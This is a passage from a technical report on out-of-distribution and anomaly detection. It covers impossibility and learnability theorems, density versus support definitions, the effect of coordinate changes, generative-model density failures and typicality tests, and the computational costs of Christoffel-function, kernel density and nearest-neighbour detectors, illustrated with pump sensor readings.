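A guarantee on false alarms doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses. Researchers disagree about whether low density or lying outside the support better defines unfamiliar inputs, and whether either definition is good enough.

### Every detector fails against some source

Seleznova and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for OOD detection. For any detector and any familiar distribution, there is an unfamiliar distribution against which the detector does no better than guessing. The proof is short. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector flags, and let P_in(A) and P_out(A) be the probabilities that a familiar and an unfamiliar input fall in it. If half of the test inputs are unfamiliar, the detector's error rate is

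$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+P_{\text{in}}(A)-P_{\text{out}}(A)\bigr)$$

Guessing has an error rate of 1/2, so the detector does no better than guessing whenever P_out(A) is at most P_in(A). This holds for any unfamiliar distribution concentrated on inputs that the detector accepts.

For example, balls of radius 1.75 around the six pump readings reject only the 2.5% of normal readings that are above 9.75. But they accept everything from −1.75 to 3.75. If a worn bearing produces readings only between 3 and 3.5, the detector misses all of them, and its error rate is about 51%.

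The theorem shows that no detector can be guaranteed to work on every source, but a detector may still work well on real pump faults. The theorem also includes the case where the unfamiliar distribution is identical to the familiar one, which no detector could be expected to handle.

If the analyst knew both the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and half of the inputs were unfamiliar, the best detector would flag an input whenever its density was higher under the unfamiliar distribution. Whether it flags a given input therefore depends on the source of the unfamiliar inputs. A reading of 8 has a density of 0.1 in normal running. If a fault produces readings spread evenly from 7 to 9, their density at 8 is 0.5, so the best detector flags the reading. If the fault's readings are spread evenly from 0 to 20, their density at 8 is only 0.05, so the best detector accepts it. Seleznova and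 colleagues find this counterintuitive because the source of an input doesn't affect what the model predicts for it.

### The support as the target

Seleznova and colleagues prefer a detector that flags exactly the inputs outside the support. This detector is optimal for any unfamiliar distribution, but only because the definition of an error has changed. If a fault produced readings only between 6 and 7, the detector would accept all of them. The old definition would count every acceptance as an error, but the new one treats those readings as familiar, so accepting them is correct.

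Whether that is acceptable depends on the detector's purpose. Seleznova and colleagues want to know when a classifier's answer is reliable, so they define the familiar distribution as the inputs that the model can classify correctly. A model that reports the pump's speed would be right about a reading of 7 even if the pump was broken, so that reading would count as familiar, but an engineer looking for broken pumps would want the detector to flag it. Even when the purpose is to judge reliability, the analyst has only training data, whose support need not match the inputs that the model gets right, because classifiers misclassify some inputs from their training distribution and correctly classify some from outside it.

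The support is also a poor target if it fills the whole space, as a Gaussian's does. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the data makes the support fill the space. Suppose the pump's sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading of 4 is then 20 standard deviations from the nearest noise-free reading. Its density is about 10⁻⁸⁹, which is still above zero, so 4 lies inside the support, as does every other number.

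In practice, the analyst would ignore such tiny densities and use a level set that holds, say, 99.9% of the probability. For the noisy pump, that level set is close to the original support. But the analyst is now estimating a density level set, so any objection to using density applies here too.

### What a learner can do with familiar data alone

A learner may be unable to find the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data even when their supports don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out which further assumptions allow the learner to find it. The learner knows a collection of possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, but sees samples only from the familiar distribution in one pair. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any desired error and confidence, a single sample size is enough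 for every pair. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always stops with a good enough detector, but the number of samples it needs depends on the pair and may have no upper limit across pairs.

| Assumptions besides disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known τ between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the familiar supports have a known maximum diameter |
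| A familiar or unfamiliar density that changes no faster than a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the familiar supports have a known maximum diameter |
| A convex familiar support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| A convex familiar support and a familiar distribution with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Without assumptions, any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. To be safe against all of them, a learner has to flag many familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner can get its expected error below α(1 − α) on every pair, where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test. If half are unfamiliar, this bound is 25%.

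If the gap τ is known, the learner can use a union of balls of radius τ around the training points. No unfamiliar input falls inside these balls, and the false-alarm rate falls towards zero as n grows. This is Devroye and Wise's estimator, with the radius chosen using knowledge about the unfamiliar data.

Limits on how fast a density can change have a similar effect. If the unfamiliar density has such a limit, it must be low near familiar inputs, so small balls around the training points contain little unfamiliar probability. If the familiar density has the limit, it must fall gradually to zero at the edge of the support, so the learner can estimate it and accept the regions where it is high enough. The pump's density doesn't meet this condition because it drops abruptly from 0.3 to zero at a reading of 2.

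For convex supports, the natural estimate is the convex hull of the training data, which always lies inside the support. On a line, the hull is the interval from the lowest to the highest reading, and it learns uniformly. In the plane, it can fail badly. Suppose 99% of the familiar probability lies exactly on the edge of a disc and the other 1% lies inside it. The hull of a finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at the sampled points, so it covers at most 1% of the probability.

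If the familiar distribution has a density, it places no probability exactly on the edge, and the hull covers nearly all of the distribution's probability once the sample is large enough. But a distribution with a density can have 99% of its probability in a very thin ring. The thinner the ring, the more points the learner needs, so no single sample size works for every ring.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that non-uniform learnability may help explain why detectors often work in practice despite earlier impossibility results. However, every positive result in the table assumes disjoint supports, and some also need constants such as τ. We cannot use familiar data to confirm assumptions about the unfamiliar distribution.

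One way to get information about that distribution is to look at the test inputs. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) give the learner n labelled training inputs and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs. The algorithm considers every classifier in a chosen family that agrees with all the training labels. It then declines to answer on some of the test inputs, which it chooses to minimise the worst possible cost if any of these classifiers could be the true one. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the expected cost per test input is at most

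$$c\,T+\frac{2D\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

Here D is the VC dimension of the family, and T is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if their supports are disjoint. With c = 0.2, T = 0.1, D = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.05, whereas declining every input would give a loss of 0.2.

This algorithm can label an input far from the training data if all the remaining classifiers agree on it, so it doesn't need to determine whether the input is inside the support. But the bound assumes that one rule in the family gives the correct label for every training and test input. The bound doesn't cover a chest X-ray sent to a retinal grading program, because the X-ray has no correct retinal grade.

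### A change of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's main objection to density applies even if the analyst knows the density exactly. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information about an input, so they propose that, with unlimited data, no such continuous change should affect the detector's verdict. Density scores break this rule. If a map f takes x to new coordinates, the density becomes

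$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p(x)}{\lvert\det J_f(x)\rvert}$$

where J_f(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume there. Stretching a region lowers the density in it.

Taking logarithms of the pump's readings reversed the order of two densities. A different map can remove every difference in density between normal readings. Suppose the new scale starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 for each unit of vibration up to a reading of 2, then by 0.1 for each unit after that. The density is now 0.3/0.3 = 1 in the lower clump and 0.1/0.1 = 1 in the upper clump, so a density score can no longer distinguish between readings of 1 and 8. A reading of 4 moves to 0.8, which is still in a gap where the density is zero.

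Le Lan and Dinh describe a similar map for any number of dimensions, provided the density is positive throughout a convex support. It replaces each coordinate in turn with its cumulative probability, given the coordinates before it, which produces a uniform distribution on a cube. They also prove that a map that changes just one coordinate can give the points almost any densities the analyst chooses. In two or more dimensions, another map can swap the densities of two chosen points by twisting a small region that contains both, while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even a model that turns all its data into a standard Gaussian, as many generative models do, doesn't determine which inputs should have low density.

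Their example with coloured pixels needs no such artificial map. Nearly all the pixels are almost black, with colours spread over a cube with sides of length 10. About one in a thousand is white, with colours in a cube with sides of length 1, so the density is about 0.001 in both cubes. One pixel in 10,000 is a slightly lighter shade of black, also in a cube with sides of length 1, where the density is 0.0001. A density score therefore flags these slightly lighter black pixels as anomalies, although most people would pick out the white ones.

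A continuous map with a continuous inverse takes the support of a distribution to the support of the transformed distribution, so an input outside the support stays outside. The ideal support detector therefore passes Le Lan and Dinh's test. Passing doesn't help if the support is the whole space, because the analyst must then use a level set of the density, which depends on the coordinates.

Estimates of the support from a finite sample also depend on the coordinates. On the original scale, the impossible reading of 4 is 2 from its nearest neighbour and the normal reading of 9.5 is 1.5 from its nearest neighbour, so a radius between 1.5 and 2 classifies both correctly. Suppose the engineer instead records the square of each reading, which is proportional to the vibration's energy. The six training readings become 0, 1, 4, 36, 49 and 64. The reading of 4 becomes 16, which is 12 from its nearest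 neighbour, and 9.5 becomes 90.25, which is 26.25 from its nearest neighbour. Any radius large enough to accept 9.5 now also accepts 4.

More data would fix this for the support estimator, since with enough readings, small balls cover the support on either scale and leave the gap empty. It wouldn't fix the density score, because the true densities themselves change with the scale. Coordinates can still affect how much data a support estimator needs and whether the convergence theorems apply. A logarithm stretches the pump's lower clump to minus infinity, so the support is no longer bounded. A continuous map can turn a disc into a square, whose corners violate the rolling-ball condition. The Christoffel score is unaffected by a change of coordinates only if the change is affine.

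People choose cameras, image formats and resolutions for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection, and each choice changes the density. An analyst who uses a density score therefore needs a reason to trust the coordinates, even if, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, people rarely choose coordinates to confuse a detector. The objection doesn't prove that density scores fail in any particular set of coordinates.

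### When density is the best possible score

One remedy is to divide the familiar density by a second density that describes where the analyst expects unfamiliar inputs. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. This remedy requires the analyst to guess what unfamiliar inputs look like. An ordinary density score also relies on such a guess, because it is equivalent to dividing by a uniform density.

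Järve and colleagues prove that if the unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed, ranking inputs by familiar density gives the highest possible AUROC. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density catches the largest possible share of unfamiliar inputs at every false-alarm rate. If the unfamiliar density is constant, this ratio ranks inputs in the same order as one over the familiar density.

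But a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another. If the pump's faults are spread evenly over the original scale, the ratio is three times as high at a reading of 8 as at a reading of 1, but if they are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, it is 2.7 times as high at 1 as at 8. Choosing the coordinates for a density score therefore means choosing which faults to expect.

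Sun and colleagues prove that kNN scoring is Bayes-optimal under a similar assumption, that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region of the familiar data and never occur inside it. They also place the edge of that region exactly where the detector starts to flag inputs, so under these assumptions the detector cannot miss any unfamiliar inputs. The proof justifies the kNN score when nothing is known about the unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't predict how many real ones the detector will miss.

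### Generative models that preferred unfamiliar images

A generative model learns a distribution from examples and can produce new ones. Some types also give a density for any input, which made them natural candidates for OOD detection. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that these densities could be badly misleading. They trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

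They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and SVHN images averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A typical SVHN image therefore had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image, even though the model was trained on CIFAR-10. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to new clothing images, with averages of 1.833 for the digits and 2.958 for the clothing.

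Two other types of generative model had the same problem. The effect wasn't symmetric, since a model trained on SVHN did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

Glow is an invertible map from images to a Gaussian, so its density for an image is the Gaussian density at the mapped point times a factor for the change in volume. SVHN images had slightly lower Gaussian densities than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the volume factor reversed the order. This looks like Le Lan and Dinh's objection in a real model. But the volume factor cannot be the whole explanation, because SVHN still had the higher densities when Nalisnick and colleagues used a version of Glow whose volume factor is the same for every image. They attribute this to the means and variances of the two image sets and the curvature of the model's density.

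### High density where no samples fall

A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how data with a lower variance can get a higher density. If each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin and falls with distance from it. A sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 1,000, and the distance is about √1000, or 31.6. Roughly 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin.

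The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample. Yet the chance that a sample falls within 20 units of the origin is below 10⁻⁶⁸, because that ball contains so little volume compared with the shell farther out. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate would lie about 15.8 units from the origin. The density there is about e³⁷⁵ times the density at a typical familiar sample, so a density score would accept all of the unfamiliar data.

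Most of the other detectors in this report would also accept the origin. Its Mahalanobis distance is zero. It is about 31.6 from each training point, while two samples are typically about 45 apart. It therefore scores as more familiar than new samples by kNN distance, unless the training set is astronomically large. The smallest region that holds 95% of the probability is a ball of radius 32.8, which includes the origin.

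*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a test that flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. The typical set consists of inputs whose log density is close to the distribution's average log density. For the Gaussian, this is the shell around radius 31.6. The test compares the average negative log density of one or more new inputs with the average over the training data. It flags the inputs if the difference exceeds a threshold set by resampling held-out familiar data.

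The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where plain density had failed, but its success on the same pair of image sets varied greatly between generative models. Its weakness is that it uses only the density. A point with 31.6 as its first coordinate and 0 for the other 999 passes the test because it is the typical distance from the origin, although no real sample would have a coordinate 31.6 standard deviations from the mean. More generally, the test can fail if the typical set of the unfamiliar data lies inside that of the familiar data.

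The theory is also less secure for images than for Gaussians. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the known results showing that samples concentrate in a typical set cover only certain classes of distribution, such as those with a concave log density. Typicality also depends on the coordinates. If a change of coordinates makes the density uniform, every input in the support has exactly the average log density, so the typicality test flags none of them.

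Le Lan and Dinh conclude that these failures would persist even with a perfect density model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead assume that the familiar and unfamiliar images have disjoint supports, and attribute the failures to errors in the estimated density. Under that assumption, the true density of familiar images is zero on every SVHN image, so a perfect model would flag them all in any coordinates. The dispute therefore depends on whether the supports are disjoint, which we cannot determine from a finite set of images.

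### Density in a diffusion model's latent space

Järve and colleagues tested whether density works better on a network's features than on pixels. They took image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and computed the features of the training images. They then trained a diffusion model on each set of features. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, and it gives an invertible path between a feature vector and a point in a standard Gaussian. The density of the feature vector is the Gaussian density at that point times a factor for the change in volume along the path.

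The full density and the Gaussian density alone each served as a score. The unfamiliar test images were either "near", meaning similar to the training images, or "far", such as textures and house numbers. The table gives the AUROC for both scores, for two simpler density estimates on the same features, and for the best of six established detectors.

| Familiar data and test | Full density | Gaussian density alone | Single Gaussian fitted to features | KDE | Best of six others |
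|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion scores were nearly as good as the best detectors and far better than the KDE. On ImageNet-200, the full density was barely better than guessing on near images and did worse than a single fitted Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. The features were good enough, since other detectors that used them, including Sun and colleagues' kNN distance, did much better. However, the kNN method scales each feature vector to length one, so it doesn't measure density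 in the same coordinates.

The two diffusion scores measure the density of the same inputs under the same model, but in different coordinates linked by an invertible map. Their AUROCs on ImageNet-200 differ by about 0.07, so the choice of coordinates measurably affects detection even when the map was not designed to disrupt it.

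## What each method costs as data and dimension grow

Density scores take a lot of computation when the number of training points n is large, and polynomial detectors do when the dimension p is large. The table shows how each method's computation scales, without constant factors, where s = C(p+d, d) is the number of rows in the moment matrix. The minimum-volume set and the Christoffel score use an SOS polynomial of degree 2d, so both need an s-by-s matrix.

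| Method | Fitting time | Memory after fitting | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KDE | None, for a given h | np | np |
| Exact kNN distance | None, for a given k | np | np |
| Christoffel function | ns² + s³ | s² | s² |
| Minimum-volume SOS set | s⁶ + ns⁴ per step of a general solver | s² | s² |

A KDE or kNN detector has nothing to fit, but it computes n distances for every query. A Christoffel detector passes over the data once to build the moment matrix, inverts it, and can then discard the training points.

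Suppose an engineer has a million readings from six sensors. An exact KDE stores six million numbers, or 48 MB, and needs about six million multiplications per query. A Christoffel score with d = 4 stores a 210-by-210 matrix, or 0.35 MB, and needs about 44,000 multiplications per query. Another million readings would double the KDE's memory and query time but leave the Christoffel score's unchanged.

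### The size of the moment matrix

For a fixed degree d, the number of rows grows roughly like the d-th power of the dimension. The Christoffel score needs fewer multiplications per query than an exact KDE when there are more than s²/p training points. The last column of this table gives that threshold.

| p | d | Rows, C(p+d, d) | Memory in double precision | Break-even n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
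| 6 | 4 | 210 | 0.35 MB | 7,350 |
| 50 | 4 | 316,251 | 800 GB | 2 billion |
| 512 | 2 | 131,841 | 139 GB | 34 million |

The last row matches the 512-dimensional network features that Sun and colleagues used for kNN scoring. Besides the memory it needs at that size, the moment matrix has no inverse if n is less than s, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. At d = 1, where the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance, the matrix has 513 rows and takes up about 2 MB.

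### Solving for a minimum-volume set

Fitting a minimum-volume set takes much more computation than inverting a matrix of the same size. *Using SOS for Optimal Semialgebraic Representation of Sets* (2018) solves a slightly different problem from the L1 problem described earlier. It writes the polynomial as v(x)ᵀA v(x), requires it to be at most 1 at every training point, and maximises the logarithm of the determinant of A. This minimises the volume of an ellipsoid in the space of monomials. According to *Geometry of 3D Environments and Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2016), the hope is that this also shrinks the region in the original space, and for quadratic polynomials the method gives the smallest ellipsoid.

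The unknowns are the entries of A, which is symmetric, so 210 rows give 22,155 unknowns. A general interior-point solver sets up a linear system in all the unknowns at every step, and here that system alone takes 3.9 GB of memory. The problem is much easier in three dimensions, where a polynomial of degree 6 needs only a 20-by-20 matrix. *Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials With and Without Semidefinite Programming* (2018) describes fitting such regions to 3D meshes with tens of thousands of points in a few seconds.

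The determinant version also has a cheaper solution. At the optimum, A is the inverse of a weighted moment matrix, divided by s:

$$A=\frac{1}{s}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v(x_i)v(x_i)^{T}\Bigr)^{-1},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1$$

The region is therefore the set where a weighted Christoffel score is at most s. A solver can start with equal weights, then repeatedly compute the scores and multiply each weight by its point's score divided by s. Each round takes about as much computation as fitting one Christoffel function.

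For the six pump readings with d = 2, the best weights are 0.31 on each of the readings 0 and 8, 0.19 on each of 2 and 6, and zero on 1 and 7. These weights make the region exactly 0 to 2 and 6 to 8. With equal weights, the same threshold of 3 excluded the readings at 0 and 8.

### Faster kernel sums

The simplest way to speed up a KDE is to keep only a random sample of the training points. Without their scaling factor, the Gaussian bumps each have a height between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 sampled points are then enough to estimate the average height at a given input to within 0.01 with 99% probability, however large the full training set is. Wagner (2026) points out in *New Bounds for Kernel Sums via Fast Spherical Embeddings* that the query time therefore need not depend on the training set size n.

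Random Fourier features remove the need to store any training points. They rest on the identity

$$e^{-\|x-y\|^{2}/2h^{2}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(\omega^{T}x)\cos(\omega^{T}y)+\sin(\omega^{T}x)\sin(\omega^{T}y)\bigr]$$

where ω is a random Gaussian vector whose entries have standard deviation 1/h. The analyst draws many such vectors, computes the sines and cosines for every training point, and stores only their averages. For a new input, the detector computes the same sines and cosines, multiplies each by the stored average, and averages the results over the draws. An error of ε requires about 1/ε² random vectors, so a KDE in this form can be as compact as a polynomial.

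Multiplying an input by that many unstructured vectors takes about p/ε² operations. Fastfood (2013) makes this much faster by replacing the vectors with a structured random matrix. Wagner's bound for a method that applies Fastfood twice still grew with the diameter of the data, and in May 2026 Wagner asked whether about p + 1/ε² operations could be enough whatever the diameter. *Random Fourier Features in Near-Linear Time* (Mahabadi, Silwal and Wagner, 2026) proved in October that they are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that no feature map with the same accuracy can be much faster. For p = 512 and ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of operations from about 5 million to about 10,500, before constants and logarithmic factors.

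The weakness for anomaly detection is that ε is an absolute error. With h = 0.5, the average bump height is 0.20 at a pump reading of 1.5, 0.0019 at 9.5 and 0.0001 at 4. Estimates with an error of 0.01 still rank 1.5 above the other two, but they can rank 9.5 and 4 in either order.

A relative error, such as 10% of the true value, would preserve these differences, but achieving it takes more computation. Plain sampling needs about 1/(με²) points, where μ is the lowest average height the analyst wants to estimate. *Spectral Toolkit of Algorithms for Graphs* (2024) notes that when μ is about 1/n, sampling is no better than using every point. *Faster Kernel Matrix Algebra via Density Estimation* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2021) cites a method that takes about p/(μ^0.173 ε²) operations per query. For μ = 10⁻⁶, the factor that depends on μ is about 11, compared with a million for sampling.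 *Even Faster Kernel Matrix Linear Algebra via Density Estimation* (Shah, Silwal and Xu, 2025) reports that the exponent of 0.173 was still the best known in October 2025.

*Dynamic Similarity Graph Construction with Kernel Density Estimation* (2025) outlines the method, which groups the training points by the height of their bumps at the input, with each group's heights about half those of the group before. If the heights add up to a known total, each group can hold only a limited number of points, and that limit roughly doubles from one group to the next. The method can therefore sample a smaller fraction of the points in the low groups, where each point adds little to the total. It finds the sampled points by locality-sensitive hashing, which uses random functions that tend to put nearby points in the same bucket.

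The method needs more computation as μ, the lowest density it must estimate accurately, falls, and a detector's threshold usually lies at a low density. But an analyst who only wants a yes or no can set μ at the threshold, because the detector flags every input below it regardless of the exact density.

The fast Gauss transform, an older method, is also quick in low dimensions. But its running time grows exponentially with the dimension p, so it is unsuitable for high-dimensional data (*Improved Algorithms for Kernel Matrix-Vector Multiplication Under Sparsity Assumptions*, 2025).

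### Approximate neighbour search

Hashing also speeds up computing the kNN distance, since the search compares the input only with training points in matching buckets. The search may miss the nearest neighbour and return a point somewhat further away. Danait, Das and Bhore (2025) also reduce memory in *Sublinear Sketches for Approximate Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Density Estimation*. For a stream of n points that meets certain assumptions, they store only a fraction n^(−η) of them, where η is between 0 and 1. With a million points and η = 0.5, that is one point in a thousand.

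An approximate search tends to make inputs look less familiar than they are. The analyst can allow for this by scoring the held-out data with the same approximate search. The guarantee on false alarms still holds, because it applies to any fixed score. However, the search's errors may make it harder to tell familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart.

Kernel sums and neighbour search are closely related. With a narrow bandwidth, a few neighbours contribute nearly all of the kernel sum, and *DEANN* (2021) uses approximate neighbour search to speed up KDE. A narrow Gaussian kernel is also almost a yes-or-no test of whether a point is nearby. *Hashing-Based-Estimators for Kernel Density in High Dimensions* (2018) uses this to show that a fast enough method for computing kernel sums would also solve approximate neighbour search, so known limits on the speed of neighbour search apply to kernel sums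 too.

### A matrix the size of the training set

When the moment matrix has more rows than there are training points, it is cheaper to work with an n-by-n matrix. Askari, Yang and El Ghaoui (2018), in *Kernel-based Outlier Detection using the Inverse Christoffel Function*, add a small multiple ρ of the identity matrix to the moment matrix, which guarantees that it has an inverse. A standard matrix identity then turns the score into

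$$Q_\rho(x)=\frac{1}{\rho}\Bigl[(1+x^{T}x)^{d}-g^{T}(G+\rho I)^{-1}g\Bigr]$$

Here G is the n-by-n matrix with entries (1 + x_iᵀx_j)^d / n, and g is the vector with entries (1 + x_iᵀx)^d / √n. The formula doesn't require listing the monomials, so the degree d affects the entries of G but not its size. Another kernel, such as a Gaussian, can replace (1 + xᵀx′)^d.

Building and inverting the kernelised matrix takes about n²p + n³ operations, compared with about s³ for inverting the full moment matrix. Askari and colleagues ran both versions at d = 2 on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and the full version ran out of memory on 7 of 15 data sets. The smallest p among those seven was 274, in a data set of heart recordings. Its moment matrix has 37,950 rows and takes up 11.5 GB, while its kernelised matrix has only 452 rows, one per data point.

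The kernelised version has to store all the training points, because g compares the input with each of them. With n = 100,000, G would need 80 GB. Unlike the original score, Q_ρ depends on the units of measurement, because of the term ρI. If the original matrix has an inverse, Q_ρ is never larger than the original score and approaches it as ρ goes to zero.

### Updating the inverse in a stream

A monitor may need to add new familiar inputs to its training data as they arrive. For a KDE or kNN detector, this means storing one more point. A Christoffel detector has to update an inverse matrix, but it doesn't have to start again. If B is n times the moment matrix and v is the vector of monomials for the new point, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives

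$$(B+vv^{T})^{-1}=B^{-1}-\frac{B^{-1}v\,v^{T}B^{-1}}{1+v^{T}B^{-1}v}$$

Grivet and Travé-Massuyès (2026), in *Cost Trade-offs in Matrix Inversion Updates for Streaming Outlier Detection*, count about 4s² operations for this update and 5s³/6 for a new inversion, where s is the number of rows in the matrix. With p = 8 and d = 5, s is 1,287 and the update needs about 270 times fewer operations. On a laptop it was only 11 times faster (0.008 seconds compared with 0.086), because the count ignores memory access and the efficiency of library routines for large matrices.

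The Woodbury identity updates the inverse for a whole batch of new points at once. Adding 100 points this way took 0.023 seconds, compared with 0.082 for a new inversion and 0.485 for 100 single updates. Grivet and Travé-Massuyès recommend the Sherman–Morrison formula for one point, the Woodbury identity for up to about s/3 points, and a new inversion for larger batches. They tested this rule only in Python on ordinary processors.

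Updating is unsafe if the first inverse is unreliable. Grivet and Travé-Massuyès computed an inverse from 1,250 points, fewer than the matrix's 1,287 rows, and then updated it with 750 more. The updated inverse was useless, but a new inversion from all 2,000 points was accurate to about 13 decimal places. It is therefore safer to wait until n is comfortably above s before relying on updates.

### Splitting the variables into small groups

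If some variables affect each other only through others, one large moment matrix can give way to many small ones. Lasserre and Slot (2024), in *A Christoffel-like function for high-dimensional support inference in graphical models*, assume that the analyst has a graph of these dependencies. Suppose there are three variables, and x₁ and x₃ are independent once x₂ is known. The joint density is then the density of the pair (x₁, x₂), times the density of the pair (x₂, x₃), divided by the density of x₂. Lasserre and Slot combine Christoffel scores in the same way:

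$$\Gamma(x)=\frac{Q(x_1,x_2)\;Q(x_2,x_3)}{Q(x_2)}$$

They limit the degree in each variable separately to d, so a group of g variables needs a matrix with (d+1)^g rows. For 50 sensors along a pipeline, each linked only to its immediate neighbours, the score combines 49 pairs and 48 single sensors. At d = 4, the largest matrix has 25 rows instead of 316,251.

Lasserre and Slot prove that, under mild conditions, growth is still polynomial inside the support and exponential outside it for almost every point. The saving disappears if all the variables depend on each other. With six such variables and d = 4, the matrix would have 15,625 rows, compared with 210 for the ordinary Christoffel function.

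The result also depends on the graph being right. If an analyst wrongly treats all the variables as independent, the score is a product of one-variable scores, so an impossible combination of individually ordinary values gets an ordinary score.

### Compressing the input first

*CLOE* (Billet, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) instead compresses each input to eight numbers and computes the Christoffel score on those. It compresses them with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder shortens the input and a decoder tries to reconstruct it. With eight numbers and a degree between 2 and 6, the moment matrix has between 45 and 3,003 rows, whatever the original dimension.

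For the first ten passes over the data, the autoencoder learns only to reconstruct its inputs. Billet and colleagues then add the average Christoffel score of the compressed data to the reconstruction error. They adjust the score's weight for each batch so that neither term dominates.

For each batch, Billet and colleagues build the moment matrix from 80% of the points, then score the whole batch. The points used to build the matrix always have the same average score, so they add only a constant to the loss. Only the scores of the other 20% show whether new in-distribution inputs would fall within the estimated region. After training, the researchers recompute the matrix from all the training data and set the threshold at the highest training score.

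Training took between 33 seconds and an hour on eight processor cores, without a graphics card, and scoring one input took about a millisecond. The finished detector consists of the encoder, one matrix and a threshold, so it doesn't need the training points. The theorems about the support apply to the eight numbers the encoder produces rather than to the original input, so if the encoder maps an unfamiliar input to the same eight numbers as a familiar one, the detector gives both the same score.

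### A Christoffel function of distances

Grivet and colleagues' univariate Christoffel function, published in June 2026, avoids the large matrix without using a graph or a neural network. It reduces the training data to a list of squared distances from the input, t_i = ‖x_i − x‖², and measures how unusual the value 0 would be in that list. If the input is far from all the data, every distance is well above zero, so 0 looks like an outlier.

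To compute the score at degree d, the detector averages the powers of the distances and puts them in a matrix with d + 1 rows:

$$H_{jk}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i^{\,j+k},\qquad j,k=0,\dots,d$$

The matrix H is the moment matrix of the squared distances. It is a Hankel matrix, meaning each entry depends only on the sum of its row and column numbers. At t = 0, the vector of monomials (1, t, …, t^d) is (1, 0, …, 0), so the score is the top-left entry of H⁻¹. At d = 8, H has nine rows, whatever the dimension of the data.

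At d = 1, the score is 1 plus the square of the mean of the t_i divided by their variance. For the pump reading of 4, the squared distances to the six training readings are 16, 9, 4, 4, 9 and 16. Their mean is 9.67 and their variance is 24.22, so the score is 4.9. The table compares the new score with the full Christoffel score at degree 2.

| New reading | Full score, degree 2 | Univariate score, degree 1 |
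|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (inside a clump) | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 (in the gap) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 9.5 (just past a clump) | 21.6 | 2.3 |

The univariate score correctly ranks 4 as the least familiar reading, but the full score rates 9.5 as far less familiar than 4. The training readings score between 1.9 and 2.0, so a threshold just above that range would still wrongly flag 9.5.

The univariate score is never higher than the full score at twice the degree. Write U_d for the univariate score and Q_2d for the full one. The full score comes from the smallest average square of any polynomial P of degree at most 2d with P(x) = 1. Now take any one-variable polynomial r of degree at most d with r(0) = 1, and let

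$$P(z)=r\bigl(\lVert z-x\rVert^{2}\bigr)$$

This P has degree at most 2d in z and equals 1 at x, so it is one of the polynomials allowed in the full problem. The univariate problem minimises over these polynomials only. A minimum over fewer candidates cannot be lower, and the score is one over the minimum, so

$$U_d(x)\;\le\;Q_{2d}(x)$$

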